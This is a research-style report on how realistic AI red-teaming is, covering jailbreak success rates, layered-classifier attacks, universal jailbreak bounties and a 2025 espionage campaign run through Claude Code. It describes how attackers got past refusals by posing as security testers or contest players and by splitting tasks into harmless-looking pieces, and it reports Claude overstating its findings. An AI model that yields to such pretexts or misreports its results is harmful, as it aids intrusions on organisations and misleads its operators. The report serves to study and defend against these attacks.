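# Whether AI red-teaming tests the attack paths real adversaries use

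## What red-teaming tests, and why its realism is disputed

Red-teaming tests a system by having people play its adversary and seeing how far their attacks get. In AI, the attackers mostly type requests into a chatbot and try to get an answer that its developer has trained it to withhold. Developers and regulators both rely on such tests when they explain how they manage the risks of AI. Critics doubt that a capable criminal or a hostile state would attack this way. If the critics are right, a model can pass its tests and still do little to hinder these adversaries.

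### From war games to prompts

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a board game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812 for war-gaming, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. After 2001, testers began trying doors and deceiving staff as well as probing software. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the American standards body NIST, which likewise defines a red team as a group with permission to emulate a potential adversary's attack.

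In that tradition, the target was an organisation, including its staff and habits. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) still used the word in this sense, for attacks on an organisation's "systems and practices". ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes that event as a set of prompt-hacking challenges open to almost anyone. In October 2023, a US executive order defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" and gave harmful or discriminatory outputs as its leading example.

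*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that definition too vague to base rules on. It also examined six exercises that companies and others had made public. When organisers gave crowdworkers little time, some kept returning to whichever topic produced harmful answers most easily, so harder topics may have gone untested. An adversary with a particular goal does not choose it by how easily the model produces harmful answers. The range of goals is still narrow in *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to do red-teaming automatically. That model is given two kinds of goal: content-policy violations, and prompt injections, which are instructions slipped to a model to turn it against its user or operator. However, *GPT-Red* does require the attacking model to stay within the access a realistic adversary would have.

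### A safe and the ways into it

In this report, a safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model, such as trained refusals, account checks, bans, and classifiers. Classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers and block the forbidden ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of forbidden goals) on which an attack works.

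An attack path is the whole sequence of steps by which an adversary reaches a goal. In *Attack Trees*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier considers a thief who wants to open a safe. The thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. Learning the combination may only require finding the paper on which the owner wrote it down. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what they can reach. A stranger with a drill and an hour alone in the house fits a different threat model from a cleaner who knows where the owner keeps her notes, and they would take different paths to open the safe.

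Suppose the owner hires a locksmith, who works on the lock for a week and fails to open it. Even if the test is flawless, it tells the owner about her lock and not whether her money is safe. To use invented numbers, say a thief would succeed nine times in ten by picking the lock and six times in ten by cutting, at about the same cost. The owner then fits a better lock, and picking works only one time in ten. The locksmith records a ninefold improvement, but the owner's risk has fallen only from 90 percent to 60, because the thief switches to cutting. The opposite mistake is just as easy. A locksmith who opens the lock in a minute has shown that it is a bad lock, but if the combination is taped to the desk, no thief was going to pick it, and a new lock would not make the money safer.

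An article in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, made the same observation about encryption, which protects data until "it becomes easier to get the information some other way".

An adversary whose request an AI model refuses might find a jailbreak. They might also split the project into tasks that each look harmless, take the request to another model, use a stolen account, retrain a model whose parameters anyone can download, or do the work without AI. How much a sound test of refusals shows about whether an adversary would reach the goal depends on the easiest path, meaning the one that offers that adversary the best return. A tester who has examined only the refusals does not know which path that is.

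### Three complaints that travel together

People who call red-teaming unrealistic may be making any of three criticisms. The first is that testers use techniques real attackers don't bother with. The second is that testers attack the wrong part of the system, usually the model, when the weakness lies in the surrounding software, accounts and people. The third is that testers assume the wrong adversary, someone with different goals, more knowledge or a different budget than the people who do harm.

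A red-teaming exercise can answer one complaint about realism and still be open to another. A tester who chats with a model in plain language, as a fraudster would, uses a realistic technique but may be testing a component the fraudster would bypass. A team that attacks a whole company by realistic means may be imitating a bored teenager when the danger is a foreign intelligence service. Each complaint also needs its own evidence. Judging the technique requires records of what attackers did, judging the choice of component requires a map of the system, and judging the choice of adversary requires knowledge of who the attackers are.

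In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teams look only at the model, ignore easier paths to the same end, and speculate about threats without grounding them in intelligence on actual attackers. Their best evidence is for the first criticism. They sorted 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming of ordinary computer systems by the stages of an attack that each reported. The AI papers reported no scanning of the target, no analysis of its vulnerabilities and no exploitation of conventional software. None of the other papers reported exploiting an AI component. The comparison covers only published papers, though, and companies do work they do not publish. Sinha and colleagues also record the opposing view that AI differs so much from software that applying computer-security practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field.

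### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The dispute over realism predates chatbots and began with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model makes an error. The efficient way to make them is to compute gradients, which measure how much, and in which direction, the model's output changes when each part of the input changes a little. The attacker alters the input slightly in the most damaging direction, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the model makes an error. Computing the gradients directly requires access to the model's internals. Without that access, an attacker can work on a substitute model or send the target many queries.

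*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether anyone outside research attacks AI systems by computing gradients. The question came from a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". The six authors, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then put together three case studies.

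One case involved a commercial detector of phishing websites, pages that imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small set of the others and found simple tricks that have been known for decades, with no sign of gradient-based methods. This is good evidence about attackers' techniques, but the sample included only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong.

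Testing a model on its own can miss the defenses around it. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, all of which combine machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block attacks that depend on volume, including the repeated querying that many research attacks need. Deep learning is used mostly in the bottom layer, which few events reach, so a researcher who fools only the deep-learning model has beaten a component that most spam never encounters. The verdict also comes late and draws on several layers, so a spammer may not learn what gave them away.

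Apruzzese and colleagues used a 2021 contest to examine how much effort an attack takes. According to the organiser's account, CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each still looked the same in a browser but seven detection models rated it legitimate. The maximum score was 70 points, and ties went to the team that had sent the models fewer queries. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last of the leading teams to finish, while the third-place team used 608 and finished first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers normally measure the effort of an attack in queries, and by that measure the winners were the better attackers. But a criminal who pays for labour might well prefer the third-place team because it finished sooner.

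The paper also includes a literature review. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reaches milder conclusions than its title suggests. It recommends that researchers model the whole system an attacker faces and include labour in the cost of an attack. It describes earlier papers as individually correct and finds a problem only in the field as a whole. The slides for the talk end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, and the poster calls for forensic work that might detect such attacks.

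The finding has persisted partly because it is repeated. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection systems, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no search of its own. Practitioners at Microsoft had already reached a similar view of generative AI. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is that breaking an AI system does not require gradients.

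*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a decent reply to the complaint about technique. It grants that an attacker may make random changes and keep whichever works best, but treats this as roughly the same search as its own gradient method, which computes the changes instead of choosing them at random. If so, a tester can use gradients as a shortcut to weaknesses that a patient attacker would also find by guessing, and the complaint is much weaker. However, the paper assumes this equivalence, and an attacker who knows phishing pages well may make entirely different guesses.

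### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares the access that researchers assume attackers have with the access outsiders have in practice. It draws on a 2023 survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, covering outsiders' access to training data, models, inputs and outputs. The six kinds of attack that researchers study most were each possible in at least some of the cases described, which is evidence against dismissing the research as unrealistic. But researchers were still "too generous with the attacker". Attacks that fool a model using full knowledge of its internals matched the access described in 4.1 percent of replies, compared with 34.6 percent for attacks that need no such knowledge.

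The mismatch in the number of queries is odder. In most of the papers they compared on attacks without inside knowledge, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of respondents allowed a number in that range. More than a third allowed none, about 15 percent allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit.

Grosse and colleagues measured access but did not ask who would try to attack. They also excluded people who work only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their result may not carry over to such tools. Anyone can query a public chatbot, and anyone can inspect the internals of a model with downloadable parameters. For those systems, it is often accurate to assume that attackers have generous access.

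Critics of jailbreak research have accordingly turned to other objections. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 machine-learning workshop, accepts that worst-case attackers armed with advanced optimisation have a place in research, but argues that they fill too much of the literature, given that people can write adversarial inputs for a chatbot far more easily than for an image classifier. It argues that researchers have meanwhile mostly ignored a very common adversary, the person who jailbreaks a model over several turns of conversation. The talk also objects that many benchmarks do not match developers' newer policies, which have moved away from judgmental refusals. These benchmarks may count an answer the developer allows as a "successful attack", so a success rate can be high even if no safeguard was broken. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando similarly worries that jailbreaks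 are turning into "a new ImageNet competition", after the image-recognition benchmark on which research groups competed for years, and teach little about security.

### The case for assuming the worst

Security engineers have long answered the demand for realism by pointing out that future attackers may do things current ones don't. Schneier, in *Cryptography, Security and the Future*, advises designers to assume that their adversaries are better than they really are, because a widely used system has to withstand later attackers as well as those its builders knew. Machine learning research supports this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and got past seven with newly adapted attacks, though those seven would have passed a test limited to attacks already seen.

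*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest statement of the position. It starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that the adversary should be assumed to know everything about the design except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A defence that survives such an adversary also survives less informed ones, but surviving those does not show that it would survive a better-informed one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same assumption to language models and also grants the attacker ample computing power, so that a result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the tester's limited computing power.

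Worst-case testing is useful even where nobody would attack. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching the failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the usual threat model for images, in which the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, "does not perfectly match real-world threats", and they doubt that anyone has much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs. They defend the test by arguing that a model that fails this easy, well-defined challenge will almost certainly fail harder ones.

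The two camps directly disagree about whether attackers with limited knowledge are worth studying. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those are the common kind. Both can be right, about different harms. A spam filter that stops the 95 percent of spammers who are careless prevents most of the harm. Where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, testers have to assume the most capable attacker who might try.

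Worst-case testing is therefore a strong reply to the complaint about technique, and a fair reply to the complaint about the adversary as far as skill and knowledge go. It does little to answer the complaint that red-teaming tests the wrong part of the system. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) states that the guarantee holds "within a specified threat model", and the worst case in these studies is the worst input to a model, which excludes attacks that use a stolen account or a different model. Carlini and colleagues make it a rule of fair evaluation that an attack on a defence must stay within the threat model its designers stated. An attack outside that threat model may be useful to know about, but it does not count as a break. The rule is sensible for comparing defences, but it lets a developer truthfully report a safeguard as unbroken even after an adversary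 has bypassed it and achieved their goal.

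## Jailbreak tests of guarded frontier models

A jailbreak test starts with a list of forbidden goals. An attacker, a person or another model, has a limited number of attempts to get the guarded system to help with each goal. A judge decides which answers gave that help, and the tester reports the attack success rate. That rate depends on the safeguards, but also heavily on the tester's choice of goals, attacker and judge.

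### From a list of goals to a percentage

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on three Anthropic models, starting with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and adding Fable 5.1 some months later. The test used a list of 7,826 goals in ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child exploitation. The attacker was a language model that did not refuse requests. In one method, it rewrote its request over up to three rounds in response to the target's replies. In another, it made a single persuasive request. It also disguised requests in fixed ways, such as by encoding them. When an automatic scorer flagged an answer as harmful, five judge models from different companies reviewed it, and the answer counted as a jailbreak if at least four agreed it was harmful.

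| Confirmed jailbreaks, as a share of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over several rounds | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Single persuasive request | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |

A whole search counts as one attempt here, however many requests it contains. (A fourth method covered only part of the list.)

The rates depend heavily on how many of the five judges must agree. For the first two methods combined, Opus 4.8's rate is 10.4 percent if one vote is enough, 5.8 percent under the four-vote rule and 1.4 percent if all five must agree. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule.

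Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44 percent of these attempts, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8. Among the searches that drew an answer, success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7 percent against Fable 5 and 10.1 percent against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5 leads under search largely because it declines more often. That is a fair description of how the model behaves once it answers, but attempts that get no answer are still failed attacks.

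Fable 5.1 faced a different attacker model from the other two, which may explain part of its apparent decline. Franco also left out the filters and monitoring that surround a deployed product, and expects them to lower the rates in practice.

### Two percent per attempt

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For models released in November 2026, the figures for chemical and biological weapons are 1.4 and 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also runs public contests, which it relaunched in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the contest that ended on 27 November, between 0.3 and 11.4 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. All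 such figures quickly go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports scores that change from one day to the next, apparently because developers keep adjusting their safeguards.

An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 percent per attempt, the chance is 18 percent over ten attempts and 87 percent over a hundred. An attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 1.4 percent, and after about 12 at Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7 percent. Under these assumptions, the fourfold difference in the published rates amounts to about 38 extra attempts, which might take a patient attacker an afternoon.

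Attempts are rarely independent, though, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the 2 percent is an average across goals, and attempts always succeed on one goal in fifty and never on the rest. A hundred attempts at a randomly chosen goal then have a 2 percent chance of at least one success, the same as a single attempt. Franco's results show a milder form of this. About half of the successful searches against the two Fable models succeeded in the first of the three rounds, compared with the third or so expected if the chances were equal in each round. The goals that remained after the first round were probably harder for that attacker.

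By contrast, learning from earlier attempts can make later ones more likely to succeed. For *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's researchers had one model attack another, either in separate attempts or in a sequence where it could see how earlier attempts had gone. With the same number of attempts, the sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with more attempts. The task was to make the target break its operator's instructions, so the size of the effect may differ for forbidden requests. An attacker can also reuse a technique from one goal to the next, which makes later attempts much more likely to succeed than the first. However, the provider may notice the failures and close the account before the attacker can make a hundred attempts.

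OpenAI trained GPT-Red to exploit this kind of feedback. Training rewarded GPT-Red when an attack worked, and rewarded the defending models, which trained alongside it, for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against the target more often than the human contestants had. Against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, the success rate in the same setting was below 4 percent, even without the additional protections of a deployed product.

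These are good results for automated testing, but most of them concern prompt injection and show much less about a user who wants forbidden help. In the jailbreak part of the training, OpenAI discarded attacks that already contained the forbidden content and asked for it in another form, since the user would learn nothing new. It also discarded attacks that did not resemble a plausible conversation. A real attacker has no reason to keep the conversation plausible unless implausible requests are more likely to fail.

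### Beating the layers one at a time

Some developers now use one classifier to check requests before they reach the model and another to check the model's answers. If the two classifiers and the model each let through one attack in ten, independently of one another, only one attack in a thousand would pass all three. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this arrangement withstands an attacker who targets each layer separately.

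The researchers built their own version from open-weight models and set the classifiers so strictly that they refused 15 percent of harmless requests. An existing persuasion-based attack then never succeeded on a set of requests about catastrophic harm. The researchers next developed an attack for each layer in turn and combined them, which raised the success rate to 71 percent. When they prepared the attack on a different system, without prior access to the target, it still succeeded 33 percent of the time.

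An attacker who knows which layer of safeguards blocked a request can work on defeating the layers one at a time, which can take far fewer attempts than defeating them all at once. The attacker had this information in STACK's main experiment, and users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could also see it at the time. Hiding it should help, but STACK's 33 percent success rate with attacks developed without access to the target system suggests that hiding it would not be enough.

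McKenzie and colleagues attacked a small model and not a commercial system, so the 71 percent does not estimate how a commercial system would fare. The zero was weak evidence of security because it came from an attack that nobody had adapted to the defence, and the same caution applies to tests of commercial systems. McKenzie and colleagues also say that a time-limited exercise by human red-teamers may be a good proxy for attackers of low to medium sophistication, but could greatly overestimate how secure a system is against better ones.

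### The search for universal jailbreaks

Universal jailbreaks work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Developers pay outsiders to look for them. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for one that enabled misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic scores such attempts. Participants have to find one strategy that draws detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. Judge models compare each answer with a list of harmful details, and an answer counts if it contains at least half as many of them as an unguarded model's answer. Against an older set of classifiers, participants found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Against the newest set, they made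 about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found no jailbreak that worked on all eight. Their best one drew answers to more than five of the questions and took 30 hours to find.

Cunningham and colleagues' rate of one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is not directly comparable to the 1.4 percent on Gray Swan's tracker. They counted jailbreaks that worked on most of the list, while Gray Swan counts single successes.

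Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that bounty participants also failed to find a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation, announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried the method on Anthropic's deployed classifiers with 25 harmful biology requests, and between 92 and 100 percent got through, depending on the model. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore good evidence that a system can resist people with the participants' skills and tools, but weaker evidence that it can resist a well-equipped laboratory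 or state.

The institute usually reports how long its own experts needed to jailbreak a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The time for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but the team had broken every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

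The research nonprofit FAR.AI, where much of the work on STACK took place, has estimated the cost of finding universal jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the goals in at least one area, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations of techniques, 63 met this standard against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each universal jailbreak found cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. No combination met the standard against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

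Skill changes these prices a lot. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted them. But every attack in the study was fixed in advance and did not adapt to the target's replies, and the strongest models now resist fixed attacks best. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the number of jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN that still worked on successive Anthropic models fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 11 on Fable 5. In Franco's study, fixed disguises succeeded against Fable 5 in 0.04 percent of attempts and searches in 5 percent. The clean leaderboard results show that cheap, ready-made attacks fail, but they give little evidence of how well the models resist an attacker who adapts.

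### How much effort is realistic?

An earlier paper, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), tried to separate attacks that someone might mount from those that only work in a laboratory. It limited how much computing power an attack could use and how far its text could depart from natural language, as measured against the word sequences in a trillion-token collection of text. Even the best attacks, once adapted to these limits, struggled to succeed more than 40 percent of the time against the models of that period. The paper concluded that chatbots were less vulnerable to jailbreaks than people had believed.

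The limits suited the attacks of 2024, many of which used heavy computation to produce near-gibberish strings. They do not exclude a persuasive request in ordinary English, which is fluent, takes almost no computation, and succeeded against Fable 5.1 nearly as often as a full search did.

Hours of expert work are a better measure, and they partly address the complaint by Apruzzese and colleagues that research on attacks ignores human labour. Dollar figures need more care. The $58 figure assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the figure measures how hard an attack is to find, not a market price. An adversary would also consider the risk of drawing attention, which matters more to someone planning a weapon than to a contestant with permission to attack.

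### Would the answers help anyone?

Methods for judging jailbreaks can mistake a confident answer for a correct one. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, gathered 154 answers from models that had chosen to give false information while appearing helpful. Five judging methods, including some in common use, accepted between 57 and 96 percent of them as successful jailbreaks. The paper's own method, which breaks an answer into steps, checks each one against the web, and checks that their order is workable, still accepted 42 percent. Nobody verified that all 154 answers were wrong, so a few of these acceptances may have been correct.

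Wu and colleagues then applied their method to samples of answers that four public benchmarks had recorded as successes. It rejected 22, 35 and 51 percent of the answers in three of the samples and none in the fourth. Each sample had only 49 to 77 answers, and a rejection doesn't prove that the original label was wrong. The method can also pass instructions that are correct but too vague to follow. Even so, a substantial part of the reported success rate on some benchmarks may come from answers that would not work.

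It would be risky to count on jailbreaks making the strongest models much less accurate. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to Anthropic models answering multiple-choice science questions. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost on average 33 percent of its normal accuracy, partly because it could not decode the more elaborately disguised prompts. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent, and only about 2 percent under the AI Security Institute's automated method. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses in a safety argument.

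Answering multiple-choice science questions is very different from guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. In a preliminary experiment with Opus 4.6 on a longer task that required the model to act over many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40 percent on average. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce performance most on the tasks where a would-be weapon-maker most needs help, but one experiment is not enough to establish this.

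After a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, public information, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders had no agreed scale for checking it. Quartz (2026) reports that the company is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it gives, how broadly it works, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. Tests for universal jailbreaks already cover breadth, and FAR.AI's prices are a rough guide to discoverability. An ordinary success rate is almost no help in judging how much capability a jailbreak gives or how easily someone could turn it into a weapon.

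### The novice with one model

The emphasis on universal jailbreaks makes most sense for an adversary who wants to do great harm, lacks the expertise, and hopes that a model can replace an expert. Davies describes universal jailbreaks as a way to carry out harmful processes "that require many model interactions". Suppose a project requires answers to eight forbidden questions and each attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time. Without a reusable jailbreak, the novice needs 20 attempts per question on average, or 160 in all, and each failure gives the provider a chance to notice. The novice may also be unable to tell which answers are wrong. With a reliable universal jailbreak, about eight requests are enough.

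This adversary is odd because they know too little chemistry to manage without help but can spend 30 hours defeating classifiers as well as a professional does. The usual justification is that one skilled person may publish or sell a jailbreak, which many unskilled people can then use until the developer blocks it. It is reasonable to test for that threat by having experts search for universal jailbreaks that novices could not find themselves.

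The assumption holds as long as the adversary depends on the guarded model. It weakens if an open-weight model, or a competing model with weaker safeguards, is good enough for the adversary's purpose. It also leaves out anyone who breaks in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes the danger as the misuse of "legitimately accessed" systems.

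The assumption does not fit experts well. For one of their two lists of goals, Timm and colleagues avoided requests that simple rewording could make harmless, because a judge cannot score those cleanly. That makes sense for measuring refusals, but it excludes the requests a knowledgeable adversary would be most likely to make. A trained chemist who lacks one detail may know how to ask for it the way any chemist would. If the model answers, no safeguard has failed, so the answer does not raise the measured success rate.

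## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and other software, so Claude was carrying out attacks as well as giving advice. The hackers were professionals who presented their requests as routine security testing.

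Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

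### How the operators ran the campaign

The human operators chose a target and entered it into software they had built to coordinate the work. This orchestration layer used Claude to divide each attack into small technical jobs, which it gave to separate instances of Claude called sub-agents. One sub-agent might scan a network for weaknesses while another checked whether a password worked. The software tracked the results and used them to set the next jobs. The sub-agents mostly ran ordinary open-source security-testing tools, and the group focused its own programming on connecting those tools to Claude.

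People stepped in at a few points, such as before the first break-in and before data was stolen. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pattern and pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the estimate may leave out work the operators did elsewhere, such as building the orchestration layer.

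Claude also sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What outsiders could check

Many security experts were unimpressed. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) reports complaints that Anthropic gave too little detail and that AI's role in the attacks was unclear. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports similar doubts about how autonomous the operation was. According to The Stack, critics also complained that defenders had learned little they could use, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated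 out of existence.

The critics have a point about the evidence, since Anthropic named no victims and published none of the operators' conversations with Claude. It gave some of its reasons for blaming China in an interview with CyberScoop: the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese operations, its targets would interest Chinese intelligence, and it worked office hours and paused for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic said it had further evidence that it could not disclose. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, now lists the campaign with a "likely China nexus", but the entry draws on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

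These doubts mostly concern who the hackers were and how much Claude did without them. They matter less for Anthropic's account of how the hackers got past Claude's refusals, because the company had direct records of that. A dramatic story about its model's abilities may have suited Anthropic, but it had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its safeguards.

### A false story and a divided task

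The operators got Claude to cooperate in two ways. They falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the harmful project into tasks that each looked harmless, a technique called decomposition. The sub-agents received these tasks without the context that would have shown their purpose.

The attackers' false claim to be security testers was a jailbreak, and a single-request jailbreak test could have caught it. Testers often invent persuasive reasons for forbidden requests, and this is an obvious one to try. Deciding what the test should count as a failure is harder. Companies do hire people to break into their systems, and Claude is supposed to be useful to them. The same request may be legitimate or criminal depending on whether the system's owner has given permission, which Claude usually cannot check. A test can show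 that a model accepts the claim, but the developer still has to decide how often the model should accept it.

A single-request test would probably have missed how the attackers split the operation into separate tasks. A judge that sees only a list of the services running on a server will correctly mark the answer as harmless. The tester would have to give the model a series of tasks and assess whether the results together amounted to a break-in.

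It is unclear how much the role-play and the splitting of work into smaller tasks each contributed. Many of the tasks were innocent only if the false story was true. For example, trying out a set of passwords on a company's computers is normal for a tester the company has hired and a crime for almost anyone else. Anthropic calls the role-play "the key" to persuading Claude, but *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) states that the campaign got past safeguards "primarily by decomposition". Settling this would require giving Claude the same work with and without the false story, both whole and in pieces, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

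Anthropic attributes its detection of the campaign to the "sustained nature of the attack". Neither the refusals nor a check on any single request exposed it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them. The speed that made Claude useful to the hackers probably also made them easier to notice, and a group that worked more slowly might have avoided detection for longer. An attack success rate doesn't measure this kind of detection, because it records whether a request got through, not whether anyone later noticed the person making it.

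### Jailbreaks that take two tries

Other hackers have used equally simple lies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system it had already compromised. When Gemini declined, the group claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, in which contestants practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini helped. After that, the group began many of its requests with the same excuse.

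An Iranian state-sponsored group posed to Gemini as a student finishing a university project or as someone writing a paper. The group also asked for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its operations.

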